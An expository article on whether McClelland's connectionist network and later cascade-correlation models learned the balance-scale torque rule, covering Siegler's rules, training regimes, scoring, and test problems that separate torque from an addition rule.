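# Judging whether a neural network has learned the balance-scale rule

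## The balance-scale task, the torque rule and the question

The balance-scale task tests reasoning about two quantities at once, weight and distance. A person, usually a child, looks at a beam resting on a central pivot (the fulcrum) with weights on both arms, and says which side will go down or whether the beam will stay level. The psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget, who described the task in 1958, wanted to know when children come to see that more of one quantity can make up for less of the other. Since the late 1980s, psychologists have also given the task to artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples. James McClelland trained a small network on it in 1989, and its answers came to resemble those of children and, later in training, those of adults. Researchers dispute whether the network had learned the rule that governs the scale or only a way of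 producing most of the same answers.

### The scale and the torque rule

The beam has equally spaced pegs on either side of the fulcrum. The experimenter stacks identical weights on one peg on each side while a pin or a block keeps the beam from moving, so the child never finds out whether an answer was right. Each problem is defined by four numbers, a weight and a distance for each side. "Weight" means the number of weights on the peg, and "distance" means how many pegs out from the fulcrum they are.

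The torque rule is to compare the torques on the two sides of the scale. The torque on one side is the weight multiplied by its distance from the fulcrum. The side with the greater torque goes down, and the scale balances if the torques are equal. For example, if there are five weights on the second peg on the left and two weights on the third peg on the right, the torques are 10 and 6, so the left side goes down.

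Few people work out the torque rule unaided, although it can be stated in one line. According to McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, children up to six or seven typically answer as if distance made no difference, and they gain some appreciation of the trade-off between weight and distance only at about eleven. Many college students have no explicit knowledge of torque. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale*, note that only a minority of adolescents and adults answer in line with the torque rule. Since most adults have not learned the rule, answering like an adult is weak evidence that a network has learned it.

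### Problem types

The psychologist Robert Siegler, whose 1976 and 1981 studies provided the framework for most later work, sorted balance problems into six types. In three of them, weight and distance do not conflict. In the other three, called conflict problems, one side has more weight and the other has its weight farther from the fulcrum. Each conflict type is named for its outcome.

Siegler's types leave out problems in which the same side has both more weight and the greater distance. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) adds these as a seventh type, "weight-distance". They are easy, since attention to either quantity alone gives the right answer, but they make up 200 of the 625 possible problems (5 × 5 × 5 × 5) in McClelland's version of the task, which uses weights and distances from 1 to 5. In the table, "3 at 2" means three weights on the second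 peg.

| Problem type | Left side | Right side | Torques | Outcome | Number among the 625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2 | 3 at 2 | 6 and 6 | level | 25 |
| Weight | 4 at 3 | 2 at 3 | 12 and 6 | left down | 100 |
| Distance | 3 at 2 | 3 at 4 | 6 and 12 | right down | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 5 at 2 | 2 at 3 | 10 and 6 | left down | 88 |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 2 | 2 at 5 | 6 and 10 | right down | 88 |
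| Conflict-balance | 2 at 4 | 4 at 2 | 8 and 8 | level | 24 |
| Weight-distance | 4 at 3 | 2 at 1 | 12 and 2 | left down | 200 |

Conflict problems make up half of a test with equal numbers of Siegler's six problem types, but slightly less than a third of all possible problems. A percentage of correct answers therefore means little without knowing which problems were on the test.

### Siegler's rules and how he scored them

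Siegler proposed that people answer by one of four procedures, each of which takes in more of the problem than the one before.

- Rule I: compare the weights. If one side has more, say that side goes down. If they are equal, say the scale balances. Ignore distance.
- Rule II: compare the weights, and if they differ, answer as in Rule I. If they are equal, compare the distances and choose the side with the greater one. If those are equal too, say the scale balances.
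- Rule III: look at both weight and distance every time. If they do not conflict, answer accordingly. If they do, "muddle through", which in practice researchers take to mean a guess among the three possible answers.
- Rule IV: compare the torques. This is the torque rule.

Each rule produces a different pattern of right and wrong answers across Siegler's six problem types. Rule I gives correct answers on balance, weight and conflict-weight problems and fails on the other three types. Rule II also gets distance problems right but otherwise does the same as Rule I. Rule III gets the three simple types right and about one conflict problem in three, and Rule IV gets everything right. One odd consequence is that children get worse at conflict-weight problems before they get better, which Schmidt and Ling (1996) list among the main regularities of the task in *A Decision-Tree Model of Balance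 Scale Development*. A child who looks only at weight gets all of these problems right without using torque, while an older child who understands that distance matters too, but cannot yet combine the two, gets only about a third right.

Siegler found the rules by interviewing children about how they solved the problems. He then designed the problem types so that he could identify which rule a child was using from the answers alone (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007, *Rule transition on the balance scale task*). This was useful for later work on networks, because a small network cannot explain how it solves a problem.

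Each person judged 24 problems, four of each type. Siegler compared their answers with those each rule would give, and scored a person as using a rule if the two differed on fewer than four problems. This requires at least 21 matches in 24, or 87.5%. McClelland and Jenkins elsewhere give the requirement as 83%, which would be 20 in 24. About 90% of the children Siegler tested fitted one of the four rules.

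The pattern of answers matters much more than the total. Rule II earns 16 out of 24 on such a test, and Rule III, with average luck in its guesses, also earns 16, so the two differ only in which 16 answers are correct. A match with Rule I, II or IV is unlikely to be an accident, since each prescribes a definite answer to every problem. Someone who guessed at random would match any given one of those three patterns on 21 or more problems less than once in ten million tests. Rule III is a looser category because it prescribes no answer on half the test.

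The method's weaknesses carry over to any network scored with it. One is the cut-off, which Jansen and van der Maas (1997) call arbitrary in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*. They replace it with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with distinct answer patterns and tests how many groups are needed to fit the data. Another is that the researcher picks the candidate rules in advance. Hofman and colleagues point out that this risks missing rules nobody thought of, and later studies did find some, including an addition rule that compares weight plus distance on each side.

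The answers children can choose from also limit what the task can reveal. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, asked children about each arm of the scale separately instead of offering the usual "left, right or balance". Of the 20 children aged four and five, nine predicted movements that a rigid beam cannot make, mostly both arms going down. None of the nine- and ten-year-olds did. The study was small and ran over video calls, but the standard format probably could not have revealed this mistake, because it doesn't let children give such an answer.

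### What a neural network is

A network of the kind McClelland used consists of units, each holding one number, its activation. Input units hold the problem and output units hold the answer. Between them lies a hidden layer, a set of units whose activations come neither from the problem directly nor from the experimenter. Connections run from input to hidden units and from hidden to output units, and every connection has a strength, which is a positive or negative number. (The usual word for it is "weight", which is unfortunate in a task about weights on a beam.) To find its own activation, a hidden unit multiplies each incoming activation by the strength of the connection it arrives on, sums the products, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

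net input of unit *i* = Σ (strength from *j* to *i* × activation of *j*) + bias of *i*

activation of *i* = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input of *i*))

A net input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a net input of 3 gives about 0.95, and a net input of −3 gives about 0.05. The output units then compute their activations in the same way from the activations of the hidden units.

Before training, the connection strengths are small random numbers and the network's answers are worthless. The training program presents a problem, lets the network compute an output, compares that output with the correct one, and changes each strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The more a strength affects the error, the more the program changes it. This effect is hard to work out for a connection into a hidden unit, because the connection influences the answer only through that unit's own connections to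 the output. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986, calculates each strength's effect by starting from the error at the output units and working back through the layers.

After training, everything the network has learned is in its connection strengths and biases. Nobody has written a rule into it, and the program has no stored rule to look up. McClelland and Jenkins write that their model "was not consulting these rules", although its behaviour could count as consistent with them under Siegler's criteria.

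### Function and relation

A table of 625 rows can list every combination of weights and distances from 1 to 5 on the two sides of the scale, along with each outcome. The left side goes down in 288 rows, the right side goes down in 288, and the scale balances in 49. The disagreement about McClelland's network comes from two ways of reading this table.

It can be read as an input-output function that takes the first four numbers of a row as input and gives the outcome as output. For example, (2, 4, 4, 2) → balance means that two weights on the fourth peg balance four weights on the second. A function gives exactly one output for each input, but naming the function doesn't specify how anything computes it.

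Someone who reads the rule as a relation treats the row as a single five-part combination, (2, 4, 4, 2, balance), with no part singled out as the output. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) formally defines a relation as a subset of the Cartesian product of several sets, which is every combination that has one member from each set. The subset contains the combinations that hold. On the balance scale, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 1,875 combinations of two weights, two distances and an outcome, and 625 of them hold. The combination (2, 4, 4, 2, left down) is one of the 1,250 that do not. Halford and colleagues describe a relation among four variables because they treat the state of the beam as the name of the relation and not as a further variable, but writing it as a fifth part doesn't change the facts.

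A function is a special case of a relation, so the two readings contain the same rows, but they lead to different questions. Halford and colleagues hold that a system with knowledge of a relation has omnidirectional access to it, meaning that it can supply any one missing component when given the others. In (2, 4, ?, 2, balance), the missing right-hand weight is 4. In (2, 4, ?, 2, left down), it can be 1, 2 or 3, and the definition allows multiple answers. The researchers compare this access to arithmetic, where a person who has learned addition tables can also subtract, perhaps less efficiently. Whether it is fair to require this of a network is a separate question.

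### Three claims

"The network has learned the balance-scale rule" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

1. The network gives the right answers, on some stated set of problems.
2. It gives them by comparing torques, so that something in its internal working corresponds to the two products and to the comparison between them.
3. It represents the relation, so that it can supply any missing part and not just the outcome.

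None of these guarantees another. A device that stores all 625 problems with their answers and looks each one up is always right, but it never computes a torque. If it can search its list by any column, it also has full omnidirectional access, still without computing torques. A calculator that multiplies weight by distance on each side and lights one of three lamps to show the outcome compares torques and is always right, but it can't take an outcome and return a weight. A student who knows the torque rule but multiplies carelessly compares torques and still gets some answers wrong.

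A network that gives the right answers conforms to the torque rule, but it uses the rule only if it gives those answers because it represents the rule and applies it. Psychologists faced this distinction with children before anyone tried networks. On the rule-based view of development, as Schapiro and McClelland describe it, a child's behaviour is "actually caused by the use of explicit rule representations". They favour the view that the child's knowledge is graded and the rules only describe it approximately. Jansen and colleagues lean towards rules, but agree that a good match with a rule's answers is not enough to show that a child uses the rule. They look for further signs, such as the same pattern in both halves of a test, or a sudden rather than gradual change from one rule to the next.

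McClelland argues that gradually adjusting connection strengths, without storing any rule, is enough to produce the orderly, rule-like judgements that people make on the scale. Halford and colleagues reply that his network computes a function of four variables but does not represent the relation among them, because it takes weights and distances as input and returns only the outcome.

Different tests address different parts of the question. Carefully chosen problems can distinguish the torque rule from simpler procedures that often give the same answers, and the pattern of errors gives some evidence of whether a system follows discrete rules or combines weight and distance in a graded way. Other kinds of problems, such as finding a missing weight, test whether the system has learned the relation itself. Researchers can also try the system on a related task to see what carries over, or examine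 whether its hidden units compute anything like a torque.

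## McClelland's network: design, training and results

McClelland (1989) used the network in *Parallel distributed processing* to illustrate what connectionist models imply about how thinking develops. These models compute through connections among simple units. McClelland and Jenkins (1991) described the network again and added a variant that Jenkins had built. They wanted to explain how children's thinking develops, so they judged the network mainly by how closely its answers followed children's.

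### Units and connections

The network has 20 input units, four hidden units and two output units. Ten input units represent the number of weights, from one to five, with five units for each arm. The other ten represent distances, also with five units for each arm. To present a problem, the program sets four input units to 1, one for the number of weights and one for the distance on each arm, and leaves the other 16 at 0.

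Because each value has its own input unit, the input doesn't encode that four weights are more than three, or that three lies between two and four. People can see this order at a glance, but the network has to learn it from the outcomes it receives in training.

Two of the hidden units receive connections only from the ten weight inputs, and the other two only from the ten distance inputs. All four connect to both output units. This gives 40 connections into the hidden layer and 8 out of it. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, so training can adjust 54 numbers in all. The output units are the first to combine weight and distance, so no hidden unit can multiply a weight by its distance.

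Hidden and output units both use the logistic formula given earlier. One output unit stands for "left side down" and the other for "right side down". The correct pattern is 1 and 0 when the left side goes down, 0 and 1 when the right side does, and 0.5 and 0.5 when the scale balances. With this output code, the network does not have to learn that balance lies between the other two outcomes.

The outputs are rarely exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, so McClelland used a threshold to convert them into answers. If one output exceeds the other by more than 0.333, the answer is that the side with the higher output goes down. Otherwise the answer is "balance". When Schapiro and McClelland re-ran the model, they instead divided the range of the left output into thirds. The three-way choice comes from the scoring, since everything inside the network is graded.

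### One conflict problem, step by step

With three weights on the second peg on the left and two on the fifth peg on the right, the torques are 6 and 10, so the right side goes down. The connection strengths in this example are illustrative and much tidier than any that training produces.

In one hypothetical set of connection strengths, the weight unit W-left has strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 from the inputs for one to five weights on the left, and 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 from the inputs for one to five weights on the right. Its net input is then the number of weights on the left minus the number on the right. The other weight unit, W-right, has the same strengths with the signs reversed. The two distance units, D-left and D-right, have the corresponding strengths from the distance inputs. W-left and D-left each have a strength of 3 to the left output and −3 to the right output, while W-right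 and D-right each have −3 and 3. All biases are 0.

1. W-left gets 0 from "three weights on the left" and 1 from "two weights on the right". Its net input is 1 and its activation 0.731. W-right has a net input of −1 and an activation of 0.269.
2. D-left gets −1 from "second peg on the left" and −2 from "fifth peg on the right". Its net input is −3 and its activation 0.047. D-right has a net input of 3 and an activation of 0.953.
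3. The left output has a net input of 3 × 0.731 − 3 × 0.269 + 3 × 0.047 − 3 × 0.953, which is about −1.33. Its activation is 0.21. The right output has a net input of 1.33 and an activation of 0.79.
4. The right output is ahead by 0.58, which is more than 0.333, so the answer is "right side down".

The answer was correct, but no step multiplied a weight by a distance. The weight units favoured the left side slightly, the distance units favoured the right side strongly, and the output units added the two influences.

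### The training regime

McClelland started each run with random connection strengths between −0.5 and 0.5. Before training, the network's outputs lie between about 0.4 and 0.6 whatever the problem, so nearly all its answers count as "balance".

He then drew up two training lists. Both contain all 625 problems, but they repeat the 125 in which the distances are equal (100 weight problems and 25 balance problems). Each of these appears five times in the first list and ten times in the second, while all other problems appear once. Equal-distance problems therefore make up 55.6% of the first list's 1,125 entries and 71.4% of the second list's 1,750.

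Training runs in epochs. In each epoch the program draws 100 problems at random from the list, presents them one at a time, and adds up the changes that backpropagation calculates for every connection. It applies the total at the end of the epoch. In the standard form of the method, the calculation is:

error term of output unit *k* = (target for *k* − activation of *k*) × activation of *k* × (1 − activation of *k*)

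error term of hidden unit *i* = activation of *i* × (1 − activation of *i*) × Σ (strength from *i* to *k* × error term of *k*)

change in the strength from *j* to *i* = 0.075 × Σ (error term of *i* × activation of *j*) + 0.9 × previous change

The sum in the second formula runs over the two output units, and the sum in the third runs over the 100 problems of the epoch. The third formula applies to both layers of connections, and also to biases if each is treated as a connection from a unit that is always at 1. The learning rate is 0.075, and the momentum is 0.9, which adds 0.9 times the previous change to each new one.

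McClelland trained two networks on each list, starting from different random strengths, for 100 epochs (10,000 presentations) each. On the longer list, each conflict problem came up about six times during training and each equal-distance problem about 57 times.

After every epoch, McClelland tested the network on one of Siegler's 24-problem tests. He had to alter a few problems because Siegler's scale had six pegs on each side. The test problems were also on the training list, so a good score is no evidence that the network could solve problems it had not been trained on.

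### Why weight came first

Repeating the equal-distance problems makes weight a better guide to the outcome than distance. Without the repetitions, someone who always goes by weight, as in Siegler's Rule I, is right on 413 of the 625 problems. Someone who always goes by distance, and says "balance" when the distances are equal, is right equally often.

| | Every problem once | Equal-distance problems five times | Equal-distance problems ten times |
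|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 625 | 1,125 | 1,750 |
| Equal-distance problems | 20.0% | 55.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct when going by weight alone | 66.1% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| Correct when going by distance alone | 66.1% | 45.6% | 36.5% |

On the longer list, a network can get seven out of eight answers right without learning anything about distance. Learning about weight reduces the error much more than learning about distance does, so the network learns about weight first.

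McClelland and Jenkins use the repetitions to represent a general assumption that children meet weight more often than distance as a reason why one thing is heavier than another, not to suggest that children practise on lopsided lists of balance problems. Alternatively, they suggest, children may already have an ordered notion of weight, but not of distance, when they first consider the scale. Schapiro and McClelland cite another possible reason from McClelland's 1995 discussion, which is that distance is more complex because it depends on two positions, those of the weights and the fulcrum. They add that the true reason for weight's dominance is not clear.

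Children attend to weight before distance, and so did the network, but McClelland arranged this through his choice of list. The simulation therefore can't explain why weight comes first in children. It can show how gradual learning appears in outward behavior when one quantity has an early advantage.

The other assumption that McClelland and Jenkins call crucial is that weight and distance have separate hidden units. This separation lets the network develop a usable code for weight while its distance units remain close to their random starting state. If every hidden unit received both kinds of input, training would shape the codes for weight and distance together. They say that combining the inputs from the start has complicated effects, but that the network's progress then looks much less like a series of stages.

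### How the answers changed

For about ten epochs, both outputs stayed close to 0.5 on all problems. Siegler's scoring counts these as "balance" answers, though neither weight nor distance had any effect yet. Over the next few epochs, the output for the side with more weight began to exceed the other, at first unreliably. The network then settled into Rule I, answering by weight and ignoring distance.

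After more epochs, the network became inconsistent on distance problems, the type that separates Rule I from Rule II. It followed Rule II only briefly before distance had enough influence to change its answers to conflict problems too. Those answers became variable, which put the network in Rule III, where it generally stayed until training ended. It did well enough on some tests to count as following Rule IV, the torque rule, but it fell back on others and never settled into that rule.

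Excluding the first phase, the four networks fitted one of Siegler's rules on 85% of their tests. About 90% of the children Siegler studied fitted one. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Siegler's is based on individual children and McClelland's on repeated tests of the same four networks, and a network's answers after one epoch are bound to resemble its answers after the next. The networks also spent much of their training in Rule III, the loosest category.

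Some of the tests that fitted no rule fell on the border between Rule I and Rule II, which also happens with children. In others the network favoured one side of the scale and so got balance problems wrong. Children rarely do this, and they seem to know that left and right are interchangeable from about the age at which Siegler could first score them. McClelland's network did not have this knowledge built in, so it had to learn everything about each arm separately.

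McClelland and Jenkins also compared the networks with people on each problem type. They sorted every test by the rule it fitted best, then averaged the percentage correct within each group. In the Rule I and II groups, the networks were very close to children, partly because of the sorting, since a test has to match most of Rule I's answers to enter the Rule I group. The Rule III group is more informative because Rule III leaves the answers to conflict problems open. In that group the networks, like people, did better on conflict-weight than on conflict-distance problems, but the gap was larger. They were also too accurate on conflict-balance problems, possibly because of the scoring. When weight and distance pull about equally hard in opposite directions, the two outputs end up close together and the answer counts as "balance". In the Rule IV group, both people and networks still had trouble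 with conflict problems, the networks more so.

### How the connections changed

For one of the networks trained on the longer list, McClelland and Jenkins show the connection strengths at four points during training. At epoch 0 they are small and random. By epoch 20, early in the Rule I phase, the weight units have become organised. One is strongly activated when there are many weights on the left and few on the right, and it excites the "left side down" output and inhibits the other. The second weight unit does the reverse. The distance connections have hardly changed.

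Between epochs 20 and 40 the network's answers continued to follow Rule I, but its distance connections were becoming ordered in the same way as its weight connections. At epoch 40 the distance connections were still slightly too weak to push the outputs out of the range that counts as "balance". After these connections grew a little more, the network moved to Rule II and then Rule III within several epochs. At epoch 100 weight still affected the outputs slightly more than distance did. Given two weights on the fourth peg against four on the second, which balance exactly, the network activated the output for the side with four weights more than the other.

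The illustrative network from the worked example shows how steady growth can look like a change of rule. Leave its weight connections alone and vary only the distance connections, both those into D-left and D-right and those out of them. For three weights on the second peg against two on the fifth, the results are:

| Distance connections | Left output | Right output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.80 | 0.20 | left side down |
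| Half strength | 0.61 | 0.39 | balance |
| Full strength | 0.21 | 0.79 | right side down |

The influence of distance grows smoothly, but the answer changes only when the difference between the outputs crosses 0.333.

Scoring is only part of the explanation, because the connections themselves grow slowly, then quickly, then level off. They start slowly because a hidden unit's error term depends on the strengths of its connections to the outputs. When those strengths are near zero, so is the error term, and the program barely changes the connections into the unit. The outgoing connections also grow slowly at first. While the incoming connections are random, the hidden unit's activation has little to do with the correct answer, so the changes from different problems mostly cancel out. Once either set of connections becomes more organized, the other starts to change faster.

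McClelland and Jenkins use their simulation to explain a result Siegler reported in 1976. He had shown the outcomes of conflict problems to five-year-olds and eight-year-olds who all followed Rule I. The older children usually moved on to Rule II or III. The younger ones stayed with Rule I or became inconsistent, although they did learn from distance problems. In the simulation, a network taken from epoch 20 and trained only on conflict problems gradually went back to random answers. A network taken from epoch 40 reached Rule II after one pass through the conflict problems. Both had been following Rule I, so the difference between them could not be seen in their answers. At epoch 20 the network encoded nothing about distance, and feedback on conflict problems only contradicted what it had learned about weight.

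Jenkins's variant follows Siegler's experiments more closely. He first trained only the weight connections until the network followed Rule I perfectly, then trained it for 40 epochs on a set of 16 problems. The network moved to Rule II when 12 of the 16 were distance problems, but stayed with Rule I when 12 were conflict problems.

Siegler had found that young Rule I children usually can't reproduce the distances on a scale they have just seen, but that they can learn from conflict problems once someone has taught them to reproduce those distances. Jenkins imitated this teaching by adding output units for distance and training the network to report which side had the greater distance. This alone did not change the network's answers about the scale, but after the same conflict training as before, it moved to Rule III. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 75% on conflict-weight problems and rose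 from 0% to 50% on the other two conflict types. Children show the same drop on conflict-weight problems.

### What McClelland claimed and what he conceded

McClelland and Jenkins's central claim is that this one way of adjusting connections can produce development that looks like a series of stages. They consider this the model's most impressive achievement. A child's answers can stay the same for a long time while the child becomes more ready to change them, and explaining the eventual change does not require a new rule or a step in the brain's maturation.

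This is much weaker than a claim that the network learned the torque rule. McClelland and Jenkins say that the network can never master Rule IV. They suspect that people can follow Rule IV strictly only by doing the arithmetic explicitly, in which case a model of implicit knowledge should fall short of it. Some of the network's tests were scored as Rule IV, but this is consistent with their view because Siegler's scoring tolerates a few errors.

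McClelland and Jenkins consider the input code perhaps the most serious weakness. Each value has its own unit, so what the network learns about three and five weights doesn't carry over to four. If the training list had left out four weights, the connections from that unit would have stayed random, and there is no unit for a sixth peg. They suggest letting each unit respond to a range of neighbouring values, which would probably allow the network to handle values between or beyond those it was trained on. They don't expect this to give it Rule IV.

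People can often describe how they solve the problems, and their descriptions tend to fit their answers. McClelland and Jenkins accept that conscious reasoning plays a part in the task and that their model leaves it out. They suggest that gradual learning like the model's might supply the material for such reasoning, but they call this "sheer speculation".

### How far success depended on slow learning

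Schmidt and Shultz (1992), in *An Investigation of Balance Scale Success*, varied the details of training and found that they matter a great deal, which suggests that gradual learning alone is not enough to produce child-like stages. They counted a run as psychologically realistic if the network passed through all four of Siegler's rules.

Schmidt and Shultz's first simulation kept McClelland's network but changed two features of its training. The equal-distance problems appeared 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times on the training list, and each epoch used a random subset of between 0.25% and 95% of the list. McClelland used 100 problems per epoch, which is 8.9% of his shorter list and 5.7% of his longer one. (Schmidt and Shultz give roughly these percentages but attach them to the wrong lists.) They ran each of the 80 combinations of these settings ten times, training 800 networks for 200 epochs each.

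None of the networks trained without repeated problems was realistic. Among the others, realistic runs were most common when the subset was between 2% and 25% of the list, and ten repetitions worked best. Learning was slowest with subsets of 1% to 5%. With large subsets, many networks quickly got stuck in a poor solution. This may be partly because McClelland's method adds up the changes from all the problems in an epoch, so a larger subset also produces a larger step.

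In a second simulation, Schmidt and Shultz changed the connections after every problem instead of once per epoch. Only 4 of 800 networks failed to learn. Smaller subsets and more repetitions both made realistic runs more likely, and the best combinations did better than McClelland's original. Again, no network was realistic without repeated problems.

The third simulation tested mixed networks, which removed the separation between weight and distance by connecting every input unit to all four hidden units. The type of network that generally learned more slowly was also more realistic. This was the separated type when the program updated the connections after every problem, and the mixed type when it updated them once per epoch. Separate hidden units are therefore not essential, although McClelland and Jenkins had called them crucial. Schmidt and Shultz conclude that gradual learning produces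 realistic stages only if something also slows it down.

Slow learning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the networks without repeated problems went through the same range of subset sizes, including the small ones that slowed learning elsewhere, and none was realistic. Something must also put weight ahead of distance. Repeating equal-distance problems is one way to do this, but Schmidt and Shultz report that suitable starting strengths or patterned noise in the training set had the same effect in other simulations. Their measure of speed was also fairly rough, since the logarithmic curve they fitted to each network's error accounted for only 57% of the variance on average. In *A Cascade-Correlation model of balance scale phenomena*, Shultz and Schmidt (1991) trained a successor model with a method that adds hidden units one at a time. This model did without the separate hidden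 units but kept the bias towards equal-distance problems.

The second simulation is also relevant to whether child-like answers are a sign that a network has learned the scale. Networks trained on more problems eliminated more of their error, but runs that realistically resembled children's behavior were more common among networks trained on fewer problems.

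## Choosing test problems that tell the torque rule from its substitutes

On some of Siegler's 24-problem tests, McClelland's networks scored high enough to count as following Rule IV, the torque rule. But a high score is evidence for the torque rule only if other procedures would score lower on the same problems, and some wrong procedures score almost as high.

### How the rival procedures score

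The table shows how many of the 625 problems with weights and distances from 1 to 5 each procedure answers correctly. A few lines of code will reproduce the counts. The addition rule picks the side with the greater sum of weight and distance, and the stored table looks up the answer.

| Procedure | 425 problems without conflict | 148 conflict problems that addition solves | 52 conflict problems that addition gets wrong | All 625 |
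|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only (Rule I) | 325 | 64 | 24 | 413 (66.1%) |
| Rule II | 425 | 64 | 24 | 513 (82.1%) |
| Rule III, average luck | 425 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 491.7 (78.7%) |
| Addition rule | 425 | 148 | 0 | 573 (91.7%) |
| Torque rule | 425 | 148 | 52 | 625 (100%) |
| Stored table | 425 | 148 | 52 | 625 (100%) |

Someone who adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them still gets more than 90% of the problems right. A more sophisticated procedure can also score lower than a simpler one. Rule III uses more of the information in the problem than Rule II but scores lower, because guessing on conflict problems gives fewer right answers than choosing the side with more weight.

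The torque rule and the stored table give the same answer to all 625 problems, so no selection of those problems can distinguish them. The addition rule differs from the torque rule on only 52 of the problems.

### Where addition and torque part

With two weights on the left side's third peg and five on the right side's first peg, the torques are 6 and 5, so the left side goes down. The sums of weight and distance are 5 and 6, so the addition rule predicts that the right side goes down. With four weights on the left side's fourth peg and three on the right side's fifth peg, the torques are 16 and 15, so the left side goes down. Both sums are 8, so the addition rule predicts balance.

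In 40 of the 52 problems, as in the one with four weights against three, the sums are equal but the torques are not. In eight others the addition rule predicts that the wrong side will go down, and in the remaining four it predicts that one side will go down although the scale balances.

A single problem of this kind proves little, because someone who looks only at weight also correctly says that four weights on the fourth peg outweigh three on the fifth. Rule I gets 24 of the 52 problems right this way. A test therefore needs a mixture of conflict-weight and conflict-distance problems from the 52, so that a preference for either quantity fails on about half of them.

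Siegler's test was not designed to distinguish people who add weight and distance from those who multiply them. If the four problems of each type are drawn at random from McClelland's 625, someone who always adds gets about 21 of the 24 right on average, and at least 20 right on about seven tests in eight. A cut-off of 20 or 21 correct answers will usually misclassify this person as using the torque rule.

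The two torques in the 52 problems never differ by more than 4, although across all 625 problems they differ by as much as 24. A system that compared torques, but imprecisely, would therefore also do badly on the 52. Including other conflict problems with close torques that addition gets right, such as five weights on the second peg against three on the third (torques 10 and 9, sums 7 and 6), helps separate the two explanations. A system that solves these but fails on the 52 is probably adding, while one that fails on both is more likely to be comparing torques imprecisely.

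A network can easily end up adding weight and distance instead of multiplying them. In the illustrative network from the earlier worked example, the left output exceeds the right exactly when weight plus distance is greater on the left. With McClelland's threshold, this network gets 533 of the 625 problems right (85.3%) but none of the 52.

The same units and connections can get every problem right if the strengths are different. Comparing torques is equivalent to comparing sums of logarithms, since log (weight × distance) = log weight + log distance. Suppose the strengths into W-left are the natural logarithms of 1 to 5 for the left-hand weights and minus those logarithms for the right-hand weights, with the signs reversed for W-right and the same pattern for distance. If the connections to the outputs have strengths of 25 and −25 in place of 3 and −3, then:

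net input of the left output = 25 × [(left weight − right weight) / (left weight + right weight) + (left distance − right distance) / (left distance + right distance)]

The right output has the same net input with the opposite sign. For four weights on the fourth peg against three on the fifth, the left output's net input is 25 × (1/7 − 1/9), or about 0.79. The outputs are 0.69 and 0.31, which is just enough for "left side down". No unbalanced problem gives a closer result, so all 625 answers are correct.

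Training would not necessarily find these strengths, and McClelland's did not. But a perfect score would not show that a network multiplies. Multiplying and adding logarithms give the same answer for weights and distances of any size, so no test problem can distinguish between them.

### Networks that reached Rule IV, and networks supplied with the torque rule

Researchers ignored the addition rule for years, in modelling and in many of the older experiments with people. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, trained networks by cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units one at a time. Their networks went through all four of Siegler's stages, but a network counted as having reached the fourth if it got at least 80% of the test problems right. Schmidt and Ling's decision-tree model met the same standard, and most people who use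 the addition rule would too.

Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, replicated and extended the cascade-correlation work, using latent class analysis to sort the networks' answers. Their evidence strongly suggested that the networks could not master torque. The networks also tended to acquire rules that nobody had seen before.

In *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, Dandurand and Shultz (2009) divided the 200 conflict problems into 148 "addition problems" and 52 "torque problems", as in the table. They set out to build a model that passes through the first three stages and then solves the torque problems too.

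Dandurand and Shultz ran 20 copies of the model. Each began with what they call an intuitive network, which learned only from examples. Its four input units took the two weights and two distances as numbers. Training started with 100 problems, and they added more as it went on. On average, nine out of ten problems had equal distances, a bias they needed to produce the early stages. At that rate, only about one training problem in a hundred is a torque problem.

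The intuitive networks passed through the first three stages in order. By the end of training, they did well on the 148 addition problems and on a Siegler-style test, which is the usual evidence that a model has learned the scale, but they did badly on the torque problems.

Dandurand and Shultz then trained a torque-rule network on the same examples plus 25 torque problems. When this network needed a new hidden unit, it could choose an ordinary one or a ready-made function:

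TR = 1 / (1 + e^(−4 × TD)) − 0.5, where TD = right torque − left torque

This function was meant to represent a school lesson on torque. A third network learned to estimate how reliable the intuitive network's answer was. If the estimate was at least 0.95, ordinary software used the intuitive network's answer. Otherwise, it used the torque-rule network's answer.

The combined model did well on all three test sets. It solved more than 90% of the 27 torque problems that Dandurand and Shultz had kept out of the extra training. The intuitive network supplied the answer to 60% of the Siegler-style problems and 47% of the addition problems, but only 9% of the torque problems.

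The result shows that a network can use a torque rule, but the network did not have to discover it. The ready-made function returns −0.48 for torques of 6 and 5, very close to its minimum of −0.5, and 0 for equal torques. The network only had to select this function and connect it to the right outputs. A gentler version of the function gave the same results. The network that estimated reliability also received the size of the torque difference as an input, so the decision to use the torque rule relied partly on torques it had not calculated itself.

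The comparison between the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of the function either. The torque-rule network had both the function and 25 more torque problems, and Dandurand and Shultz stopped the intuitive network early to keep it at the third stage. They report that in earlier work, ordinary cascade-correlation networks learned to solve torque problems from examples alone when the training included enough of them. Those networks did not go through the first three stages. So the failure on torque problems came at least partly from a training list that contained almost none of the problems on which addition fails, not from a general limit on learning from examples.

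Dandurand and Shultz think people are in a similar position. In their teaching experience, the few students who use the torque rule unprompted say they learned it in a science class. This is anecdotal, but it is plausible because a person who adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them will seldom meet a problem that reveals the mistake.

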